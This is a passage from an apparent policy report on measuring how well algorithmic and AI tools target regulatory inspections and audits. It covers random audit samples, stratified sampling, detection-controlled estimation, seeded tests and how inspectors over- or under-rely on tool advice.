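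The same overview cites an estimate by Battaglini and colleagues that replacing the least productive 10% of Italian tax audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by 38%. As Knebelmann and colleagues point out, that research used audits that had already taken place. No inspector had to carry out the algorithm's audits, so the estimate doesn't account for the kind of resistance seen in Senegal.

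### When the algorithm did better and when it did worse

The trials clearly differed in the quality of their data. The EPA's model was trained on about 15 years of inspection results, and the Dakar algorithms on thousands of professional valuations. For the tax audits in Senegal, there were too few digitised results to train a model well, so the formula relied on general ideas about what evasion looks like. Data from third parties such as customs existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Poor data cannot be the full explanation, though, because Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning algorithm would have increased the evasion detected only moderately.

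Officials' knowledge of things the data do not contain seems at least as important. Senegal's tax inspectors specialised by sector or area and knew their firms, and Peru's managers knew their analysts. The officials in Dakar knew much less about the property market. Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs of buildings, with no owner present and no chance of a bribe, and they still undervalued the expensive ones. When the researchers described an owner as retired, officials valued the same building 31% lower. But officials were better than the algorithm at not overvaluing the cheapest fifth of properties, and their valuations were closer to the algorithm's when they had local information to draw on, either because they had met the owner or because the building was rented. An experiment with environmental inspectors in India, described in a later section, also bears on the value of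 such knowledge.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. The value of a building depends heavily on its size and location, both of which are visible from above. The EPA's model predicted a single yes-or-no result. A full tax audit can involve weeks at the firm's premises, months of requests for information and a dispute over the final bill, so its yield depends on both whether evasion exists and whether inspectors can prove it. The Senegalese formula was designed to find irregular returns, not the cases that would bring in the most money, which the inspectors seem to have been good at finding.

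Adding human judgement to an algorithm helps only if the people have accurate information to add. In Peru, giving officials suggested dates helped, while replacing their judgement with automatic assignment seems to have hurt. In Dakar, however, the algorithm that depended on officials' input did worse than the one that ignored it. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that an administration that wants to avoid overtaxing the poorest owners should have officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the simpler algorithm for the rest.

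Four trials are too few to separate these explanations, especially since Dakar combined good data with limited private knowledge, while Senegal's audits combined poor data with expert officials. It is also unclear how much the EPA's officials knew about their sites beyond what was in the model's data. An agency can measure what its own officials know beyond the tool's data during a split-list trial. Before each visit, an official who knows the area but will not do the inspection records whether they expect a serious violation. Analysts then compare sites with similar scores from the tool. If inspectors find violations at 45% of the sites the official expected to fail and 15% of those expected to pass, the officials' predictions add information to the score, and the agency should combine the two. If both shares are about 30%, the predictions add nothing to the score.

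## Measuring the violations that go undetected

A field trial can show that a tool finds more violations than officials do, but it counts only the violations that inspectors found. It leaves out violations at sites nobody visited, those that inspectors missed at sites they did visit, and those that officials and AI assistants missed in documents they read. Better targeting can reduce the number at unvisited sites, but not the number that inspectors miss during visits.

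An agency can't learn either number from a rising hit rate. Suppose the invented agency with 10,000 sites raises its hit rate from 22% to 40%, finding 400 violators in 1,000 inspections. Its recall is 89% if the other 9,000 sites include 50 violators, but only 17% if they include 2,000. The hit rate is 40% in both cases, and would be the same if inspectors had overlooked another 100 violators at the sites they visited. A hit rate can also rise because compliance is getting worse everywhere, in which case the agency both finds and misses more violators.

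### Inspecting unflagged sites by lottery

The most direct way to estimate how many unvisited sites are in violation is to inspect a random audit sample, a set of sites chosen by lottery regardless of their score. Suppose the agency draws 300 of the 9,000 sites that the tool did not select, and inspectors find violations at 12. That is 4% of the sample, so about 360 of the 9,000 sites are probably in violation. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 210 to 620 sites, because the sample could by chance contain unusually few or unusually many violators.

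The agency can now estimate the recall of the tool's list:

recall = violators found ÷ (violators found + estimated violators missed)

With 400 violators found and an estimated 360 missed, recall is about 53%, and the interval for missed violators puts it between 39% and 66%. This range is imprecise, but it rules out recall of 89% or 17%, both of which were consistent with the hit rate. Narrowing the range is expensive because it takes many more inspections. If 1,200 random inspections found 48 violators, the estimate would still be 360 missed violators, with an interval of about 270 to 470.

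If the lottery turns up no violations at all, there may still be some. The rule of three gives an upper limit:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of random inspections

With no violations found in 300 random inspections, the violation rate could still be as high as 1%, or 90 of the 9,000 sites. At that rate, the chance of finding no violations in 300 inspections would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

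The lottery gives a fair estimate only if inspectors visit every site it selects. If they skip 30 of the 300 sites and find 12 violators among the rest, the sample could contain from 12 to 42 violators, and the estimate for all unflagged sites could be from 360 to 1,260. Inspectors also need to examine the sites chosen by lottery as thoroughly as those flagged by the tool, which is easier to ensure if they don't know how each site was chosen.

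A lottery also covers only the sites on the agency's list. The EPA launched a campaign to halve the rate of serious violations of the Clean Water Act, and at first counted only facilities with individual permits. Benami and colleagues note that the same type of plant may have an individual or a general permit depending on the state. In the 2018 financial year, 57% of the facilities in their data had general permits, and about 30% of these were in "significant noncompliance", about the same rate as the rest. A random sample of the facilities in the campaign would have included none of those with general permits. About three-quarters of the facilities in significant noncompliance had that status because regulators had not received their pollution reports, so the regulators' records did not show what those plants had discharged.

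### Sampling more where violations are likelier

In this example, 2,000 of the unflagged sites have middling scores and 7,000 have low ones, so most of the 300 random inspections go to sites that are almost certainly compliant. The agency can get a more precise estimate by inspecting a larger share of the sites with middling scores, where the outcome is harder to predict, and then correcting for the oversampling.

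| Score | Sites | Random inspections | Violators found | Sites each inspection represents | Estimated violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 2,000 | 150 | 21 | 13.3 | 280 |
| Low | 7,000 | 150 | 2 | 46.7 | 93 |
| Total | 9,000 | 300 | 23 | | 373 |

Each inspection in the middling group represents 13.3 sites (2,000 ÷ 150), and each in the low group represents 46.7. Multiplying the violators found in each group by its weight and adding the results gives an estimate of 373. Without the weights, the agency would apply the raw rate of 23 violators in 300 inspections to all 9,000 sites and estimate 690, nearly twice as many.

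The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best way to divide the inspections in 1934. Each group's share should be proportional to:

number of sites × √(violation rate × (1 − violation rate))

The agency has to guess the violation rates beforehand. Guesses of 14% for middling scores and 1% for low ones lead to an equal split, with 150 inspections for each group. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every site has some chance of selection. In this example, the margin of error shrinks from about 200 violators either way to about 170, roughly the improvement that 100 more inspections would bring. The low-scoring group still needs a decent sample, because one extra violator found there would raise the estimate by 47.

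The gain can be much larger. In *Open Dumps and the Global Trade in Garbage*, Gordon and Papp estimated how common open rubbish dumps are worldwide. They trained a model on known dumps, many of them reported by volunteers, and used it to search satellite data. They then checked a sample of its predictions against high-resolution images, sampling more heavily where the model was least certain. For changes over time, the variance of their estimates (the square of the standard error) was 87% lower than with an ordinary random sample of the same size. In the invented agency, the variance falls by only about a quarter, because the tool has already removed the most likely violators and its scores distinguish less sharply among the remaining sites.

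### The US tax agency's random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random audits to measure tax evasion for more than two decades. Its National Research Program draws a random sample of individual tax returns, grouped by characteristics such as income and self-employment. Examiners check almost every line of these returns, whereas ordinary audits look only at specific issues. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, a figure the Cour des comptes found France lacked, and to train the scoring model that helps it select returns for ordinary audits.

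The random audits can also show where evasion is concentrated. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), the audits for 2014 and 2015 suggest that 65% of sole proprietors under-reported their business income, by an average of about $13,500. Taxpayers as a whole misreported about 1% of the income that employers, banks and others also report in detail to the IRS, compared with about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. The IRS could not have learned this reliably by auditing only people it already suspected.

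The results arrive slowly. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, because it first had to select the returns, finish the audits and check the data. For later years it mostly assumes that compliance rates have stayed the same. The IRS therefore can't use its projected tax gap for 2021 to judge whether a tool introduced that year reduced evasion.

The program's sample has also shrunk, from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to around 14,000 a year by the early 2010s and about 4,000 for 2021. To get more from fewer audits, the IRS began using AI to select the returns, starting with those for 2019. The models predict each return's risk of non-compliance, and the IRS then draws two samples. The first, of 1,500 returns, is drawn at random from groups designed to capture new kinds of non-compliance, and every return has a chance of selection. The second, of 2,500, focuses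 on returns likely to produce a large tax change, which makes it more like enforcement than measurement.

With simple random sampling, cutting the sample from 14,000 returns to 1,500 would make the margin of error about three times as wide. Better grouping may recover some of the lost precision, but IRS officials expect the tax gap estimate to become less certain. They are considering adding data from ordinary audits, which would bring back the problem of selective labels unless they can correct for how the IRS chose those cases.

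For 2019, the IRS selected 4,000 returns the old way and 4,000 with AI, which gave it a good opportunity to compare the two methods. But it dropped the old method after that year without waiting for the results. GAO found in 2024 that the IRS had no plan for evaluating the new method and no targets for its performance. IRS officials said preliminary data looked as they had hoped.

### Combining enforcement with measurement

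The IRS runs its random audits separately from the ones meant to recover money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the population. They used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the outcome for every return the algorithm could choose, which is usually not possible in a backtest. In each simulated year, the algorithm chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000, using only results that would have been available by then.

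Their method groups returns by predicted risk. It picks a group by lottery, with better odds for riskier groups, and then picks a return at random within it. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can calculate an unbiased total:

estimated total = sum of (tax adjustment found ÷ chance of selection)

An audit that finds $5,000 on a return with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts as $50,000, because it represents ten similar returns.

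| How the algorithm chose audits | Tax recovered | Audits with no change | Bias in the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest amounts, plus some at random | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Risk-weighted lottery | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

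The risk-weighted lottery recovered more than three times as much as purely random audits and almost as much as always choosing the highest predictions. The differences among the top three rows could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues say that estimates with no guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public uses, and point out that US guidance has asked for statistically valid estimates of improper payments.

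The risk-weighted lottery's estimate is unbiased but varies a lot, which makes the choice less clear. In any one year, the method in the second row would usually be more accurate, with a typical error of about 10%, compared with about 25% for the lottery. But it relies on the model's predictions for the returns that nobody audited, and an agency can't tell from its own data when those predictions are wrong. A biased model can also be wrong in the same direction every year, while the lottery's errors tend to cancel out over several years.

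#### Exploration in customs

Random inspections can also keep a targeting tool up to date. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) reports that many customs offices reserve a small share of inspections for this purpose. The paper uses several years of import records from three African countries. Because these countries had inspected nearly every shipment, the researchers could simulate inspecting only 10%. They compared a model that always chose the shipments it rated most suspicious with one that chose a tenth of its inspections at random. Both models were retrained every week on the results of the simulated inspections.

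In one country, the first model was by the end collecting only 16% of the extra revenue that a perfect choice of shipments would have brought in, compared with 57% for the version with random inspections. Trade had changed, with one group of goods now coming from a different country, but the first model kept selecting shipments that fit the patterns it had already learned. In the other two countries, random inspections made little difference (62% against 60%, and 84% against 83%). Replacing random selection with more sophisticated ways of choosing uncertain shipments added at most about one percentage point in any of the three countries.

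These results support random inspections as insurance rather than as a reliable way to raise revenue. The simpler lottery also lets an agency estimate how much fraud it misses, a benefit that the revenue comparison leaves out. The agency can make this estimate because it knows each shipment's chance of selection. It can't easily do so with shipments that an algorithm picked for being informative.

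Insurers face the feedback problem described earlier when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's probability of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. In principle, an agency that recorded these probabilities could use the same investigations to retrain its model and to estimate the total number of violations.

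### What inspectors miss on site

So far, the calculations have assumed that inspectors find every violation at the sites they visit. If they find only a share of them, and that share is the same at flagged and unflagged sites, then:

true recall = recall estimated from the lottery × share of violations that inspectors detect

If inspectors detect 80% of violations, the invented agency's recall is about 42%, not 53%. You can't measure this shortfall with the lottery, because the inspectors who carry it out also miss violations.

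*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) shows how much food inspectors can differ. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Each inspector scored the violations independently, and the pair then compared notes. They disagreed in about 60% of the inspections.

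The county's food code covers many items, and one difference is enough to count as a disagreement. If inspectors scored 20 items and agreed on each one 95.5% of the time, they would disagree about something in 60% of visits. The 60% figure is therefore not the share of violations that inspectors missed. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed on the risks. Many of the differences were therefore about whether to cite a problem that both had seen. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched staff make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. Inspectors were more consistent on the violations most directly linked to illness, according to *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*.

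The programme also increased the number of violations inspectors recorded when working alone by 17% to 19%, compared with colleagues outside it. In a 2016 essay written with Elias, who managed the county's food programme, Ho attributes the increase to inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. If the extra citations were correct, inspectors had been leaving out at least 15% of the violations they should have recorded, which is as large as the gain many agencies could expect from a new tool.

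The county later used independent contractors to check its own inspectors. When it began displaying ratings at restaurants, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but the contractors, who observed food handling without giving the restaurant a report, found no appreciable change in the risks. Ho and Elias concluded that the ratings had made inspectors more lenient. An agency relying on citations might have concluded instead that restaurants had become safer.

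#### Two inspectors at the same site

When two people inspect the same sites independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose the first inspector finds 40 violations and the second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second inspector found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If they also found 75% of all the violations, their 50 findings imply a total of about 67:

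estimated total = first inspector's findings × second inspector's findings ÷ findings in common

Together the two inspectors found 60 different violations, so about seven went undetected. The first inspector found about 60% of the estimated total and the second about 75%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

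The estimate is too low if the inspectors miss the same kinds of violations. Ray Solis, a King County inspector with 18 years' experience, routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. If neither of two inspectors opens the slicers, their findings can overlap almost perfectly while every dirty slicer goes uncounted. If there are 20 dirty slicers, the true total in the example is 87 instead of 67. The estimate is also too low if inspectors talk during the visit, because they find more of the same violations than they would separately.

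False findings, by contrast, raise the estimate. If five of the first inspector's 40 findings are mistakes, the second inspector seems to have missed five real violations. Removing those findings lowers the estimate from 67 to 58. An expert should therefore settle the disputed findings before anyone calculates the estimate.

An agency can use the same formula when an official and an AI assistant read the same files separately. The assistant might catch violations that tired people overlook, which would make it a good second reader. But if it learned what counts as a violation from the agency's old reports, it may miss the same violations as the people who wrote them.

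#### Comparing inspectors statistically

Sending two people to every site is expensive. In the late 1980s the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method called detection-controlled estimation, which uses ordinary records of single inspections. It separates two probabilities that the records combine:

chance of finding a violation = chance that one exists × chance that the inspector detects it

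The model estimates the probability of a violation from the characteristics of the site, and the probability that an inspector detects it from the characteristics of the inspector and the visit. This works best when some factor affects detection but not compliance. For instance, food inspectors cite fewer violations late in the working day, although being inspected later doesn't make a kitchen cleaner.

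Suppose three inspectors visit similar sites and find violations at 24%, 18% and 12% of them. If the first detects every violation, the true rate is 24%, and the second and third detect 75% and 50% of violations. But if the first misses one violation in five, the true rate is 30%, and the others detect 60% and 40%. The inspection records fit both cases equally well, so the estimate of undetected violations depends on how many the analyst assumes the best inspector misses.

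Feinstein applied the method to safety inspections at US nuclear power plants and found that many violations went undetected. Ho reports that detection rates in nuclear safety range from below 10% to above 60%, depending on the inspector. These rates are model estimates, since nobody has a complete list of the violations at a nuclear plant.

The IRS uses detection-controlled estimation to adjust the results of its random audits. It estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found on each return, which requires examiners who have each audited at least about 15 returns with the same kind of income. The adjustment raises its estimate of the tax that individuals under-reported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, so nearly half of the higher figure is tax that examiners did not find. For sole proprietors' income, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

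GAO reports that IRS officials don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. It could be too small because even the best examiners miss some kinds of evasion, or too large because the examiners who find the most are sometimes wrong. The IRS says it can't audit the same taxpayer twice to find out. But it had two groups of examiners independently look for issues on the returns of people with incomes above $30 million. The specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally flagged different issues than the examiners who conduct the random audits did. This suggests that the usual examiners miss some of the same issues on complicated returns, so comparing them with one another would not reveal those issues.

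Such models can produce a wide range of estimates even with plenty of data. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year in lost tax. Its simulations included undetected fraud and activity hidden from the government. Even if a tool prevented $20 billion of fraud a year, its effect would be hard to see in an estimate with a range of $188 billion.

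### Planting violations to see who finds them

A seeded test avoids the problem of the unknown total because the testers plant the violations themselves. Airport security agencies use software that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener flags the threat, then reveals that it was false. Over many bags, the agency learns how often each screener misses each type of threat.

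The Government Accountability Office runs seeded tests of whole programmes by sending in fictitious applicants. In 2014 it applied online and by telephone for subsidised health insurance on behalf of 12 invented people, and the federal insurance marketplace approved 11 of them. These applications tested every step from application to receipt of the benefit, unlike the false X-ray images.

The investigators' 11 successes proved that the controls could fail. But they can't be used to estimate how many real applicants are frauds, or how often the controls stop the kinds of fraud that people actually attempt, because the investigators invented the cases to probe particular weaknesses. Similarly, a screener who catches 90% of false images may catch a smaller share of real weapons if smugglers hide them better than the software does. The images also test only whether the screener notices something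 on the screen, not whether the search that follows finds it.

An agency can test an assistant by planting problems in documents. It might take 100 files that experts have already checked thoroughly and add one problem to each, such as a missing safety certificate or a figure that contradicts another chapter. It should also include files without planted problems to count false alarms, and remove anything that gives the planted text away, such as a different font or editing date. The assistant then processes the files in the usual way, with the usual instructions.

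Suppose the tool reports 85 of the 100 problems. Its detection rate is probably between 77% and 91%, but it may be much worse at finding some kinds of problems than others. If 50 of the problems were each on a single page and the other 50 each required comparing two chapters, it might have found 49 of the first kind and only 36 of the second. The trial at the Central Bank of Ireland is a reason to test the two kinds separately, because staff using AI there did worse on questions that drew on the whole report.

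The agency should base the planted problems on violations it discovered through accidents, whistleblowers or court cases as well as inspections. If it uses only problems its inspectors have found before, the test will leave out whatever they tend to miss. It also needs to keep the altered files out of real cases. To learn what the agency as a whole misses, it has to count the missed problems after officials have reviewed the assistant's output. The next section covers using planted errors to test how carefully those officials check.

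### Why a second AI is not enough

Checking thousands of files by hand is slow, so an agency may want a second AI model to check the first one's work. The second model can help find files worth reviewing, but the agency can't assume its answers are correct, because both models may have learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. When violations are rare, high agreement can also be poor evidence that the models detect them. If 2% of files contain a violation and neither model flags any files, the models agree on every file and are right about 98% of them, but they miss every violation.

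A random sample checked by people can correct the second model's count. Suppose it reads 10,000 files and marks 1,000 as containing a violation. Experts who can't see its answers check 200 of the marked files and find violations in 140 (70%). They also check 400 of the 9,000 unmarked files and find violations in 8 (2%). The corrected total is:

1,000 × 70% + 9,000 × 2% = 700 + 180 = 880

The model's count of 1,000 was only 14% too high because its 300 false alarms and 180 missed violations partly cancelled out. The corrected total has a margin of error of about 140 either way, compared with about 230 if the experts had checked 600 files at random without the model. The model therefore makes the experts' time more productive even though its labels are unreliable.

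If the agency is testing an assistant, it should compare the assistant's findings with the experts' in the same sample, using the same weights. If the assistant found 112 of the 140 violations in the marked files and 2 of the 8 in the unmarked ones, its weighted recall is about 605 out of 880, or 69%. The unweighted figure, 114 out of 148 (77%), is too high.

Researchers have developed several versions of this correction for AI-labelled data. Gordon and Papp explain that these methods assume the human-checked cases represent the whole population, or that researchers can model how the two differ, so a sample of files that officials happened to reopen would not be enough. Their model of open dumps had a balanced accuracy of 90% on the examples they held back, but they didn't use its predictions directly as measurements, because dumps cover so little land that even a small bias could badly distort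 the total.

### Errors that fall unevenly

Overall recall can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 500 of the invented agency's 800 violators are in towns and 300 are in rural areas, and the tool finds 320 of the urban ones and 80 of the rural ones. Its recall is 50% overall, but 64% in towns and 27% in rural areas. People near the rural sites get less protection, and firms there have less reason to fear an inspection. Wrong flags can also be more common in some groups, and they harm the firms or taxpayers who are inspected needlessly.

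A sample that is large enough for the whole agency may be too small to compare groups. If a third of the unflagged sites are rural, 300 random inspections of these sites would include about 100 rural ones and find perhaps seven violators among them. The estimate of recall would range from 16% to 44% for rural sites and from 46% to 79% for urban ones. The agency could barely distinguish the two, and would miss a smaller difference unless it oversampled rural sites. The IRS has made such comparisons harder by cutting the number of randomly audited returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500.

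Counting every violation equally can also hide who suffers most. Benami and colleagues studied water-pollution data that show how far facilities exceeded their nitrogen limits. Among those with individual permits, one facility accounted for 40% of the total excess, measured as a percentage of each limit, while the half with the smallest excesses accounted for only 1.8%. The yes-or-no models described earlier treat these facilities alike, so they directed less attention to the worst polluters in areas with more minority residents. An agency could have equal recall in areas with more and fewer minority residents and still leave most of the pollution in one of the two groups, so it should compare the severity of missed violations as well as their number.

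Differences between inspectors can create the same kind of inequality after the tool has selected sites. King County assigns inspectors mainly by postcode, so restaurants in one area may look cleaner because their inspector is more lenient. The county's ratings therefore compared each restaurant only with others in the same area. This is fairer to the restaurants, but it can't show whether one area is less safe than another. Rotating inspectors between areas, or sending a second inspector to a random sample of sites in every area, would show this.

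### Are random inspections a waste?

Managers often object that most random inspections find nothing and burden honest people for no reason. They are partly right. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, 53% of random audits led to no change in tax, compared with 37% when the algorithm chose the highest predictions, and the random audits recovered less than a third as much money.

But an agency can choose just some of its inspections at random. Suppose the invented agency moves 100 of its 1,000 inspections from the bottom of the tool's list, where 25% of inspections find a violator, to unflagged sites chosen by lottery, where 4% do. Those 100 inspections find 4 violators instead of 25, so the agency finds 21 fewer a year, or about 5% of the 400 it would have found. After three years it will have 300 random inspections, from which it can estimate its average recall over that period. It can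 reduce the burden on compliant firms by oversampling sites with middling scores, and it also gets some protection against the kind of failure that Kim and colleagues saw in one of their three countries.

The objection is stronger where serious violations are very rare and each inspection is expensive. If only one unflagged site in 1,000 is in violation, 300 random inspections have about a three-in-four chance of finding no violations. If they find none, the agency will know only that the rate is probably below 1%, which may not be reassuring if a single violation could kill people. It would probably learn more by spending the money on second inspections and seeded tests at its most dangerous sites.

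## How staff behave when a tool advises them

Most agencies have an official review a tool's output before anyone acts on it. How many errors the official catches depends on their behaviour as well as their skill. Some officials stop checking a tool that is usually right, while others ignore advice they should follow. An evaluation that tests the tool and the staff separately will miss both problems.

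### Too much trust and too little

Automation complacency occurs when people check an automated system less because they expect it to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on it and concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both novices and experts, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

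In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers at a flight simulator to steer, manage fuel and watch an automated system that dealt with engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. When watching the system was their only task, they caught most failures whether or not its reliability changed.

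Rare violations make the problem worse. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 files, 500 of which contain a violation. It misses 50 of them, raises no false alarms and marks the other 9,550 files as clear. One in 191 of the clear files then contains a violation. A reviewer who opens clear files at random, and spots 80% of the violations in them, will find about one violation per 240 files. After weeks of finding nothing, most people would start to skim. Skimming may be sensible if an hour of checking would achieve more elsewhere, but the reviewer can't know that without an estimate of what the tool misses.

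Automation bias means following a tool's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Complacency means not checking the tool's work carefully enough. An inspector who approves an AI summary without opening the file is complacent even if the summary is accurate. An inspector who reads the whole file, sees an expired safety certificate and still accepts the tool's "clear" rating shows automation bias. In practice the two overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey explain both largely by where people direct their attention.

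People can also ignore good advice, which researchers call under-reliance, or algorithm aversion when it stems from distrust of algorithms. Under-reliance often follows a mistake that staff have seen the tool make. An inspector who has watched a tool send colleagues to a kitchen with no violations may discount its later suggestions, even if the tool is right more often than the inspector. But rejecting a suggestion is not always a mistake, because an official may have information the tool lacks or a good reason to go elsewhere.

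### What a reviewer and a tool miss together

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of violations and a tool misses 10%. If they check every file independently, and a finding by either one counts, together they miss only 20% of 10%, or 2%. Agencies that promise "a human in the loop" often seem to assume something like this.

Now suppose reviewers accept the tool's "clear" nine times in ten without looking. The share of violations that the pair misses is:

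joint miss rate = tool's miss rate × (share of clears accepted unread + share checked × reviewer's miss rate)

This gives 10% × (0.9 + 0.1 × 20%) = 9.2%. The pair still does better than the reviewer alone, but almost entirely because of the tool.

If firms change their equipment or legislators change the rules, violations may appear that the tool was not built to recognise. If this raises the tool's miss rate to 30%, the reviewer and tool together miss 27.6% of violations, more than the reviewer would miss alone.

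| Clears that reviewers accept unread | Joint miss rate if the tool misses 10% | Joint miss rate if the tool misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% |
| Half | 6% | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 9.2% | 27.6% |
| All | 10% | 30% |

If reviewers accept nine in ten of the tool's "clear" verdicts, a reviewer using the tool does worse than one working alone once the tool misses more than about 22% of violations. The agency might not notice, because a tool that misses more violations also flags fewer files, which looks like better compliance to people inside the agency.

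The 2% figure is optimistic even for diligent reviewers, because it assumes that the violations the tool misses are no harder for people to spot than the rest. If reviewers miss half of the violations the tool misses, the pair misses 5% of all violations. The formula also assumes that reviewers act on every correct flag. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten, they lose another 9% of all violations. This raises the diligent pair's miss rate from 2% to 11%, and the complacent pair's to 18.2%, which is only slightly better than that of a reviewer with no tool.

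### Officials who could override the advice

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the two about equally often, so the researchers found no automation bias. This shows only that people did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, and they could still have deferred too much to both.

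In the second experiment, members of the public showed what the researchers call selective adherence. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, had made officials more alert. If so, the result for civil servants might not last.

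In an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, *‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed the system's advice when it matched their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not affect their trust. The tool would do little to correct the mistakes of officers like these, although they would catch some of its errors.

#### Restaurant inspectors

The closest evidence to ordinary inspection work comes from restaurant inspections in a large US city. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues concluded that algorithms predicted violations better than the city's inspectors did, but that inspectors' decisions did not improve (*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, 2023). A preliminary draft of the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

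In February and March 2016, inspectors ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city then mixed their choices with the restaurants that two algorithms ranked highest, put the list in random order and asked inspectors to work down it. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The city told inspectors that data had helped to pick the extra restaurants, but did not mention algorithms.

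Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of those that only the Yelp model had ranked there and 29% of those that only the simple average had. Yet the algorithms' choices were dirtier. The city gives one point for a minor fault and five for a serious risk of food-borne illness. The inspectors' own choices averaged 6.8 points, and the algorithms' choices averaged about five points more. The two algorithms did about equally well, although the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

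Inspectors made about 227 visits to restaurants that only one method had ranked in the top 20. By a rough calculation, they would have found about 10% more violation points if they had shown no preference and visited the same share of each group, and about 40% more if they had gone to all the algorithms' choices first. Both figures assume that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited, but nobody knows whether they were. Inspectors may have skipped the cleanest of the algorithms' choices, although Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that they favoured the restaurants that the algorithms ranked highest.

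Inspectors said they had skipped suggested restaurants mostly to save travel. The records do not support this well, because an unvisited restaurant that the algorithm had chosen was often closer than the one they went to next. Inspectors also did not concentrate on more serious violations, and the restaurants they chose were not significantly more overdue for inspection. They did seem to favour older businesses, perhaps because of rules of thumb about where violations occur. Algorithm aversion is a less likely explanation, since nobody had told them that the suggestions came from an algorithm.

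Glaeser and colleagues interviewed a department in another city, where 39% of 36 inspectors had never used the algorithm's recommendations. Senegal's tax inspectors also skipped more of the cases an algorithm chose than of those they chose themselves, but the algorithm's cases turned out to be worse. Low compliance with a tool is therefore not evidence of stubbornness until someone has checked the cases that staff skipped.

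#### Child-welfare staff with wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline did much better at recognising bad advice. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases.

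The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the model, often zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Across 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, staff clearly responded to the tool. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before it, while the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%.

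But staff still used their own judgment. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% of the others. Visits to the families also supported these decisions. Social workers opened a case in more than half of the underestimated calls they investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, which suggests that they recognised some of the mistakes. The 57% rate is still well above the overall average, but this doesn't prove that the label misled staff, because many of the wrongly labelled cases may have been fairly risky anyway. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that staff corrected overestimates.

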